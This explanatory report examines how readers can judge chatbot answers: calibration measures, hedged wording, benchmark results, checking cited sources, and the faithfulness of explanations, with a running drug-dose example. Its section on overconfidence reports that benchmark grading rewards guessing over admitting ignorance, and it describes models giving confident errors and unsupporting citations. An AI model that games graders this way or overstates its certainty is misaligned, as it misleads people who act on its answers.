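Testers can also ignore how an answer sounds and simply ask again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting a date only if the model knew it, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. He was born in autumn. In their 2024 study, Yona and colleagues drew 20 extra answers to each question and defined the model's confidence in its original answer *A* as

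conf(*A*) = 1 − (number of extra answers that contradict *A*) / 20

If a chatbot answers the same question 20 times and 5 of the answers contradict a dose of 100 mg, its confidence in that dose is 75%. Repeating the question takes much more computing, and it cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", every reply was 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1.

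### Comparing confidence with results

Suppose a tester has graded 200 answers about medicines, each with a stated confidence of 90%, 70% or 50%. The numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 72% | 18 points too high |
| 70% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 5 points too low |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points too low |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the gaps. The tester sorts the *N* answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin *B*ₘ, she takes the difference between the share of right answers and the average confidence, then weights it by the size of the bin:

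ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

For the 200 answers, this gives

(100/200 × 0.18) + (60/200 × 0.05) + (40/200 × 0.05) = 0.09 + 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.115

On average, then, the stated confidence is 11.5 percentage points away from the accuracy of its group.

ECE is easy to read, but it depends on how the answers are binned and how many there are. If the tester puts all 200 answers into a single bin, their average confidence is 76%, their accuracy is 69.5%, and the ECE falls to 0.065, because overconfidence in the high-confidence answers and underconfidence in the lower-confidence ones partly cancel out. Small samples also inflate ECE. On a test of this size, a perfectly calibrated system would score about 0.04 by chance. Chance could easily explain the two 5-point gaps in the example, but not the 18-point gap.

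The Brier score avoids bins. Let *p*ᵢ be the confidence in answer *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes raise the score most. The score for the 200 answers is 0.224. If an answer has a 72% chance of being right, stating 72% gives the best expected score, so exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse.

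To measure discrimination, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it is just the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If *s*⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and *s*⁻ that of the wrong one,

AUROC = P(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ P(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻)

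With 139 right answers and 61 wrong ones, the example contains 8,479 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,186 of them and the same confidence in 3,087, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1, so these percentages barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Good calibration with poor discrimination

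If every percentage in the example were replaced with 69.5%, the labels would be perfectly calibrated, because 139 of the 200 answers are right, and the ECE would drop from 0.115 to 0. But since every answer would carry the same label, the AUROC would be 0.5 and the labels wouldn't help the reader choose which answers to check. Even the Brier score would improve, from 0.224 to 0.212, because the original labels' overconfidence at 90% worsened the score more than separating the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones improved it.

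Conversely, a chatbot that assigned 60% confidence to every right answer and 59% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, although its numbers would look meaningless until someone noticed the pattern.

Poor calibration is the easier of these faults to fix. If a test shows that answers given with 90% confidence are right 72% of the time, a developer can display "72%" instead. But changing the label doesn't identify which 28% of those answers are wrong.

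Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, think that factual errors persist in large part because models have a limited ability to distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones. In the studies of factual question answering they reviewed, AUROC, a measure of this ability, mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. One study averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and another found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions.

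To show how many correct answers this loses, they simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. Withholding enough of the less confident answers to bring the error rate down to 5% also removed 52% of the correct ones, which would be 390 of the 750 correct answers in a batch of 1,000. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The tradeoff would be even worse for the chatbot in the 200-answer example, where withholding every answer below 90% confidence would discard 67 of the 139 correct answers and lower the error rate only from 30.5% to 28%.

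The exact losses depend on the simulated distribution of confidence, and some of the AUROC values come from models that are now old. Yona and colleagues are sceptical that better methods of reading a model's internal signals will close the gap, but they acknowledge that other researchers expect this.

Researchers disagree about which property to report. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it doesn't measure whether the confidence numbers are meaningful. Yona and colleagues advise against relying on ECE because averaging hides which answers are wrong. They prefer to plot how many correct answers a model must give up to reach each error rate. What a user needs depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether "90%" is sure enough to act on needs the number to be accurate, while someone with 50 answers and time to check ten needs them ranked by how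 likely they are to be right.

### Whether wording follows a model's own uncertainty

Most users see neither a percentage nor a token probability, only a sentence with or without a hedge. The 2024 study by Yona and colleagues tested whether hedges appear where a model's answers are unstable. For a reply that makes a single claim, they defined its faithfulness as

1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

where decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds, from 0 to 1, and confidence is the agreement among repeated answers. If a chatbot gives 100 mg without any hedge (decisiveness 1) but 8 of its 20 extra answers contradict that dose (confidence 0.6), the reply scores 0.6. The researchers then averaged over confidence levels so that a model that always answered flatly would score 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and none of them hedged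 at all. Asking for hedges helped only a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra, and even then the hedges matched the model's uncertainty only weakly.

Tao and colleagues tested later models and compared wording with correctness instead of with repeated answers. These are some of their AUROC values on SimpleQA:

| Model | Ordinary wording | Wording when asked to hedge | Stated number |
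|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The wording of GPT-5's ordinary replies didn't indicate which ones were right, although the confidence numbers it stated were somewhat informative. Claude Sonnet 4's stated numbers were useless, but the hedges it gave when asked were very informative. So a tester can't assume that one kind of confidence signal can substitute for another. Agreement between repeated answers was the best signal on average, but Tao and colleagues did not report it for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

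Tao and colleagues conclude that models have usable information about their uncertainty but need explicit instructions to express it. This sounds more hopeful than the 2024 study, but the two measured different things, and GPT-5 scored only 0.53 with such instructions. Its wording improved when it was allowed to reason more before answering. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues still describe faithful wording as an unsolved problem, but they cite other work in which reasoning models, which generate lengthy working before they answer, express confidence better.

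A chatbot whose wording perfectly matched its internal uncertainty would still state some errors confidently. If it wrongly gave 500 mg as the starting dose in all 20 repeats, an unhedged "500 mg" would score 1 for faithfulness.

### Why models come out overconfident

Language models are often well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues explain that if a model gave some group of sentences too much probability overall, scaling down those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward good answers, and much less closely afterwards.

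Grading may be partly responsible. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth could give partial credit.

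OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article, compares two models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and left 1% unanswered. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left 52% unanswered. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state a confidence target *t* in their instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

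*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A mistake costs 1 point when the target is 50%, 3 points when it is 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 points when it is 90%. With the 50% target, the results above would give o4-mini a score of −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, uses the same one-point penalty in its AA-Omniscience benchmark.

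This argument identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how strongly benchmarks shape training. The high abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini shows that developers can resist the incentive. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains tone, because a grader that checks only the final answer gives "100 mg" and "probably 100 mg" the same mark.

The assured tone may come partly from the training text. Yona and colleagues (2026) note that models trained on authoritative internet text rarely express doubt. Human raters may then reinforce this tone. If they tend to choose the more assured of two equally accurate replies, training will favour assurance whether or not accuracy supports it. This is plausible, but Yona and colleagues mention it only as an objection someone might raise from a product perspective, and do not test it.

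The format of a conversation also seems to affect a chatbot's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models give an answer higher confidence when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user. They also cite research suggesting that training on human ratings can make models shift their confidence towards what the user already believes.

### Figures for current models

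The documents that developers publish with their models seldom include calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no measure of calibration. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Most of the available figures therefore come from outside researchers.

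ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what someone would get on average by guessing at random and giving 25% each time. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test.

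The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But the top two models' Brier scores are equal to three decimal places, so models lower in the ranking are better evidence that accuracy and calibration don't always go together. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, not just calibration, so a random guesser who gives 25% each time is perfectly calibrated but still gets 0.1875.

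A chatbot's high confidence can be reliable on one task and misleading on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found none that were well calibrated. The lowest average calibration errors were 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, however, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on question answering. In one condition, the model gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. In a harder condition with buried evidence, 118 of 123 answers still had a confidence of 90 or more, and 81.4% of those were right.

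According to MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, the most capable reasoning models deliver every answer with the same certainty, whether they are right or guessing. In ConfidenceBench, this was nearly true of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of Claude Opus 4.6, whose stated confidence covered the whole range and was generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Factuality benchmarks measure a related behavior, whether a model declines to answer rather than giving a wrong answer. In *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, karozieminski reports a "hallucination rate" of 86% for GPT-5.5 on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience. The benchmark calculates this rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it does not mean that 86% of the model's answers were wrong. A model that got 90 questions right and 9 wrong,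 and left 1 unanswered, would have a hallucination rate of 90%.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version from Artificial Analysis, also reports a net score, which runs from −100 to 100 and is positive when a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis reported a best net score of 4.8 when the original benchmark, with 6,000 questions, appeared in late 2025. Models have improved quickly since then, if anything by more than the scores show, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

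These figures allow a rough comparison that the rankings don't show. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and partial answers count as zero, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 68% right and 22% wrong, with about 10% partly answered or unanswered. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. When Gemini 4 Carbon gives a definite answer, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who plans to check everything may prefer the model that finds more right answers. Someone likely to act on an unchecked answer has good reason to prefer the model that gives definite answers less often.

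Developers' own figures need the same care. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. This is comparable to the 4% for Gemini 4 Argon only if both rates come from the same questions and divide by the same total. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a difficult multilingual test, where 12.1% of its answers were wrong and 55.2% were "unsure". The summary describes this as well calibrated. The results show caution, but we can't tell whether the model is calibrated without knowing how often its withheld answers would have been right.

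### Where a record stops applying

A chatbot's test results are a guide only to how it will do on similar questions. Kalai and colleagues note that unusual wording can cause errors, as when someone asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier and the model answers a more familiar version of the question. Models also struggle with rare facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A chatbot that does well on questions about common drugs may therefore be less reliable about a rare one.

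Calibration can vary with the topic as much as accuracy does. Tao and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, and found that the confidence expressed in its ordinary wording had a calibration error of 0.66 on SimpleQA and 0.27 on NQ-Open. Both sets consist of short factual questions, so a user would probably struggle to tell which one her own question resembled.

A chatbot's record can also go out of date while the product keeps its name. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had worse calibration than Google's previous generation. Settings matter too. GPT-5 had a worse Brier score at its low level of reasoning (0.141) than at its standard level (0.117), and users may not know which level produced their answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures for older models may reflect later versions than those tested at launch. Less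 than three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, because it had set up the earlier test wrongly.

Even a carefully measured average describes a group of answers, not a single answer, which is the generality problem in numerical form. In the example, 72 of the 100 answers given with 90% confidence were right. Suppose 60 of the 100 concerned the usual dose of a common drug, with 54 right, and 40 concerned combinations of medicines, with 18 right. The overall figure of 72% is then much too low for common drugs, where the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and much too high for combinations, where it is right 45% of the time.

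The 45% is the better guide for the reader who takes two other medicines, provided that the tester split the results this way. That figure is based on only 40 answers, so it could easily be off by 15 points in either direction. She also has a heart condition, and counting only answers about patients like her might leave three or four, which is too few to establish a track record.

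## Checking the sources a chatbot gives

A source can let a reader check a chatbot's answer without relying on how well the chatbot answered other people's questions. This helps when a question is very specific. Someone asking about a medicine who takes two others and has a heart condition, for example, is unlikely to find a track record for questions like hers. But the chatbot also generates the citation, which may lead nowhere or to a real document that doesn't support the answer.

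### Five checks, in order

Suppose a chatbot recommends starting labetalol at 500 mg twice daily and cites a source. The reader can run five checks on the citation, starting with the quickest, and drop it as soon as it fails one. The failures in this table are invented examples.

| Check | How to do it | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the link; if it is dead, search for the title | No search engine, library catalogue or publisher lists the guideline |
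| Does it contain the statement? | Search the document for the drug and the number | The link opens the official leaflet, which gives 100 mg |
| Does it support this claim? | Read the text around the number | A case report mentions 500 mg twice daily, but the patient reached that dose after weeks of increases |
| Is it reliable? | Find out who published it, when and on what basis | A supplement seller's blog recommends starting on 500 mg and gives no references |
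| Is it independent of the other sources? | Trace each one back to where its figure came from | Three health sites give 500 mg because all three copied the blog |

A citation that fails the check gives the answer no support, but the answer could still be right. A chatbot can attach a dead link to a correct figure of 100 mg as easily as to a wrong figure of 500 mg.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT without first checking that they existed. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, use the case to show what can happen when people rely on apparent authority. A court decision has a name, a court, a date and usually a place in a published series. These details made the invented decisions look genuine, but anyone could have looked them up and found that the decisions did not exist. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers filed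 text that had also come from ChatGPT. To check that a source exists, a reader therefore has to look outside the chatbot, for example in a catalogue or on the publisher's site.

The second and third checks catch cases where the chatbot has misused a real document. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) collected nine of the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results in January 2024, and found faulty citations in two of them. One answer stated that a booster vaccine every ten years was recommended for ages 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range, so the citation fails the second check. The other answer listed cutting taxes and raising public spending as government policies to fight inflation. These are ways to fight deflation, and the source was an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Only the third check exposes this error,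 because a reader who searched the article for "tax" might well have found the matching sentence and stopped there.

For labetalol, the third check includes confirming that the document covers the right form of the drug and the right kind of patient. Hospitals also give labetalol by injection, in different doses, so a page from an excellent hospital could list a dose that is correct for injections but wrong for tablets.

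Deciding whether a source is reliable takes more judgement. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, asked five reviewers to assess the sources behind AI-written answers about Iceland and the European Union. Reviewers commented on 77 of the web sources they objected to. The most common complaints were that the source was partisan or otherwise not objective (17 comments), that it was an opinion piece or editorial (16), and that the answer cited a secondary report when a primary source was available (15). In another seven comments, reviewers noted that the source gave no references. The name of a website isn't always enough to judge whether a page is reliable. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, also publishes opinion pieces by members of the public, and every Vísir page that reviewers marked as untrustworthy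 was one of these pieces.

The last check matters most when no single source is clearly reliable. As with chatbots that agree, a second source adds nothing if it would have repeated the first whether or not the first was right. A pharmacy website and a hospital page may both give 100 mg because both took it from the official prescribing information. Together they count as one good source, unlike three blogs with a common origin, which count as one poor source. Einarsson and colleagues describe how a journalist put an invented claim on a personal web page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day. They also cite a 2025 audit of a Kremlin-linked network of sites that publishes millions of articles a year. Leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of the responses tested, and a reader who counted sites would have found many that agreed.

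Nobody is likely to run all five checks on every citation. The reader only needs them for the claim she is going to act on. If that claim is a starting dose, she can ignore the chatbot's links and open the official leaflet. The full procedure is more useful when she does not already know where the right answer is published.

### Claiming support and showing it

A chatbot can also refer to a source without providing it. "Official guidance recommends starting on 500 mg" sounds better supported than "start on 500 mg", but it gives the reader nothing to open, so she cannot do even the first check. "The manufacturer's leaflet gives a starting dose of 100 mg" has no link either, but it identifies a document she could find.

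Biswas and Lin analysed conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release, most of them with ChatGPT and the rest with Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They kept 368,644 exchanges in which the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it. In 31.9% of these, the chatbot's answer appealed to research, reports, experts or another outside authority. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address. The correlation between the two features was 0.03, so an answer that appealed to authority was hardly more likely than any other to include an address.

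Both percentages are less certain than the sample size suggests. The program that detected appeals to authority searched for set phrases, and when a human reviewer checked about 20 of the answers it flagged, only 67% contained such an appeal. If that rate held throughout, the 31.9% would fall to 21.4%, and the ratio of appeals to addresses would fall from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Twenty cases are too few to rely on, and Biswas and Lin suggest a ratio between 10 to 1 and 20 to 1. They did not measure how many appeals the program missed, so the true share could also be higher.

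The 1.33% figure has a different problem, because many of the saved conversations leave out sources that the user may have seen on screen. The ChatGPT and Gemini records have no separate field for sources. Perplexity displays source links with its answers, yet only 0.5% of its answers in these records contain a written web address. The 1.33% therefore cannot be the share of answers that came with links. Perplexity's records do keep some source lists separately, which allows a fairer test. Among answers whose wording seemed to refer to a particular source, 39.8% had no source in the record, though some of those may have shown one on screen.

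Even with these caveats, the saved text shows no correlation between phrases such as "studies show" and the presence of a document. These phrases are common, and they give a reader little reason to expect that a document will follow.

These phrases didn't seem to stop users from asking questions. Overall, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges. After an appeal to authority, the ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who simply carried on was 18% higher than after other answers. After a web address it was 73% higher, though that estimate comes from a model with coarser controls. Links may prompt people to check, or people who are already sceptical may ask the kinds of questions that produce links. The records show only what users typed next, not whether they opened a link. A user who types "are you sure?" is asking the same system again,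 as one of the lawyers in *Mata* did.

### How often citations fail

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, gave the field two standard measures:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose an answer about labetalol makes four statements and has three citations, two of which fully support their statements. Its recall is 2/4, or 50%, and its precision is 2/3, or 67%. A chatbot can achieve perfect precision by citing a source only for the one statement it can support, so an answer may be mostly unsupported even if every citation supports its statement.

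Liu and colleagues tested four AI search products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied (precision). Those products are now several generations old.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. They judged that 31% had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attribution) and 20% had major accuracy problems. An answer could have both. The sourcing figure includes answers that should have given a source but didn't, so it is not the share of citations that were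 wrong.

Einarsson and colleagues think that invented and mismatched references are becoming rarer as models improve, though they cite 2026 work showing that even leading systems still make such mistakes. They studied a problem that may last longer, in which the citation works but the source doesn't deserve trust. They tested Evrópuvefur, a publicly funded service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union, before a referendum planned for August 2026. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of articles the service had vetted and once by searching the open web.

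Reviewers examined 187 of the web answers and objected to at least one source in 65 of them, or 35%. Of the 110 objections, 87 were that the source was untrustworthy and 23 that it was irrelevant. The 187 answers contained 1,088 citations, and reviewers objected to about 10% of them. The 35% figure is probably more useful to a reader about to use a whole answer, and the 10% figure to one about to open a single link.

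Usually only one reviewer objected to an answer's sources, and two reviewers independently objected on only six answers. All five reviewers were social science students with a background in European affairs, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that the students' views on Europe might have influenced which sources they trusted. The 35% is therefore best read as how often one informed reader would object.

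A reader could not have identified the answers with disputed sources by how they read. Reviewers judged that 90% of these answers addressed the question, compared with 93% of the others. They found the Icelandic good in 73%, compared with 83% of the others, and found no invented material in 84%, compared with 92%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Einarsson and colleagues conclude that fluency gives no signal about the sources. That may be slightly too strong, because the sample was small and the answers with disputed sources did somewhat worse on every measure. But even if the differences are real, they are far too small to help a reader identify those answers.

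The vetted archive dated from 2011 to 2013 and often had nothing on the question. Reviewers judged that its answers addressed the question 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for web search. Most of the failures were open admissions that the archive did not contain enough information. Reviewers objected to a source in only 6% of the archive's answers, but this can't be compared fairly with the figure for web search, because they could mark archive articles only as out of date. A system restricted to good sources will sometimes have none to cite, which for a question about a drug dose is much better than citing a blog.

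Telling the model which sources to prefer helped only a little. In a separate test, Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions with and without a list of trusted websites in the instructions. The list raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. The choice of sources also varied between the two tests. In the main study, web search never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the separate test, with the same model and nearly the same instructions, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. Users who ask a chatbot for reliable sources should still check which ones it chose.

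### What citations do to trust

Two experiments in the spring of 2024 measured whether citations make people trust an answer more. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let participants ask any question and showed them short answers from GPT-4 with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, every citation was a random link from someone else's question. Li and Aral used set questions and identical Google answers, with or without reference links. In some answers they replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one.

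| | Ding and colleagues | Li and Aral |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 303 | 4,927, of whom 785 saw references |
| Questions | Ten of each participant's own | Nine, mostly about public policy |
| Trust scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 7 |
| Effect of having citations | +0.39 | +0.09 |
| Faulty citations | All of them, in every answer | One link per answer, in three of the seven answers analysed |
| Effect of the faults | −0.27 relative to relevant citations | −0.02, not distinguishable from zero |

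Citations increased trust slightly in both experiments, by about 4% of the length of the scale in the first and 1.5% in the second. Giving more than one citation had no clear further effect. Ding and colleagues found average trust of 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

References increased trust even in a wrong answer. Li and Aral found that they raised trust significantly on only three of the nine topics. One of the three was inflation, where the answer recommended measures against deflation and cited an article about deflation. Reading the article's title could have alerted people to the mistake.

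The two experiments' results on faulty citations seem to conflict. Ding and colleagues report that random citations lowered trust, while Li and Aral report that participants did not react to broken or irrelevant links. The experiments' designs explain some of the difference. Ding and colleagues' participants wrote their own questions, and anyone in the random group who checked a citation would have found an unrelated website. To notice a problem, Li and Aral's participants would have had to open the one bad link among several good ones, in an answer to a question they might not care about.

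Li and Aral's result is also less certain for irrelevant links than for broken ones. They used irrelevant links in only two of the questions, and the estimated effect of −0.01 has a margin of error of at least 0.13. Irrelevant links could therefore have removed the whole 0.09 gain undetected. The estimate for broken links is more precise, but those links could still have removed about half the gain.

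The random citations in the first experiment also may not have lowered trust by as much as 0.27. Participants could see where a citation led only by holding the mouse over it, and they did this for just 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. Otherwise, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, while answers with relevant citations averaged about 8.25, judging from the reported figures. If a tenth of answers lost 0.7 points, the overall average would drop by only 0.07. Ding and colleagues also did not find that trust fell in later questions after someone had checked a random citation.

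The rest of the gap may reflect who happened to be in each group. Only 87 people saw random citations and 110 saw relevant ones. The published analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten different people, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The same caution applies to the 0.39, although in that case the larger experiment found an effect in the same direction.

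On this reading, the two experiments largely agree. Simply having a citation raises trust a little, and its quality has little influence because few people check it. People trusted answers with even random citations at least as much as answers with none.

People who did check the citations tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues expected this, reasoning that people monitor what they distrust, but checking could also have lowered their trust. When the answer had five citations, 59 of 101 participants checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 when it had one. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who had references spent about six seconds longer on each question, but the extra time didn't help them notice bad links, even on the first question, where they spent the most time.

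Readers judge a chatbot's answers better when someone has already checked them. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), crowd workers compared a well-sourced answer with a weaker one and chose which they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with truthful notes. Depending on the question, the notes listed supporting passages, linked each statement to its source or pointed out missing topics. If an answer had no source, the note said so. Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes and in 165 with them.

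That is a large change, but the test encouraged it. The notes nearly gave away which answer was worse, and the second question invited workers to reconsider. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 60% of the judgements. Even with the notes, workers did not prefer the better answer in 135 comparisons, sometimes because the weaker one was clearer or gave more practical advice. They often chose between answers to factual questions based on the sources, but several dismissed sources on matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film.

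All of these experiments measured trust, but a 2025 experiment on sources and explanations by Kim and colleagues examined whether sources help people reject wrong answers.

### When no source contains the conclusion

The five checks work best for a claim that a document could state in one sentence, such as a starting dose. The reader with a heart condition has asked a harder question. A chatbot might tell her that labetalol is suitable and cite one document on labetalol with her first medicine, another on labetalol with her second, and a third on labetalol in people with her condition. Each document could pass every check, but if none covers patients who have her condition and take both medicines, the conclusion that the combination is safe for her comes from the chatbot.

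Selection can cause a similar problem. Einarsson and colleagues point out that every source in an answer may be acceptable even though the answer presents only one side of a dispute. Suppose two good studies support a treatment, three equally good ones do not, and a chatbot cites only the first two. A reader who opened the links would find no error, and she would have to search for the other three studies herself.

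In the labetalol case, she can at least write down what each document establishes and see that she has three separate findings but no source for the step that combines them. To accept the answer, she would have to judge that step herself, which takes some knowledge of pharmacology, or show the three documents to a pharmacist.

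## Judging an explanation or displayed reasoning

A chatbot might argue to the reader with a heart condition that labetalol is safe with her first medicine, safe with her second and safe for people with her condition, so she can take all three medicines together. She can confirm the first three claims in documents, but she has to judge for herself whether the conclusion follows from them.

A reader may be justified in believing a chatbot's answer without reasons. When the chatbot does give reasons, she can ask whether they support the answer and whether they led the system to it. Users tend to treat these as one question, but they need different tests.

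### Soundness and faithfulness

An explanation is sound if the claims it starts from are true and its steps support the answer. It is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

A reader who can check every step of an explanation needs only for it to be sound, even if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its answer. In the block problem, suppose the working had no influence on the model's answer of 2 m/s², which it gave because school exercises tend to have small whole numbers as answers. The explanation would be unfaithful, but a reader who had followed the division would still know why the answer was right. If the incorrect reply were a faithful record of how the model reached 8, the reader would learn where the mistake came from, but the answer would still be wrong.

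The conclusion about the medicines doesn't follow even if all three starting claims are true. Two drugs that are each safe with labetalol might still interact with each other, or the three together might lower her blood pressure too far. A reader can notice this gap without knowing any pharmacology, but would need that knowledge to work out whether the three drugs are safe together.

Faithfulness matters when the reader cannot check the steps, or when the explanation is about the system itself. If a chatbot writes that it compared the dose with the official leaflet, that statement supports the dose only if the comparison took place. Faithfulness also matters to someone who wants to predict how the system will answer other questions. A hospital testing a chatbot would want to know whether it recommended a lower dose because of the patient's kidney function or because of her surname, even if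 the dose was right.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility and utility, which concern the user. An explanation is plausible if it seems coherent and understandable to people, and it has utility if it helps them do what they are trying to do, such as decide when to rely on a system. The incorrect working in the block problem is quite plausible because it is short, tidy and easy to follow.

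### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes have a computer check whether a proof is sound. A person or a language model can write out a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, and a program then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. The writer can mark a missing step with the word "sorry" and fill it in later, so anyone can count the remaining gaps. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten longstanding problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry".

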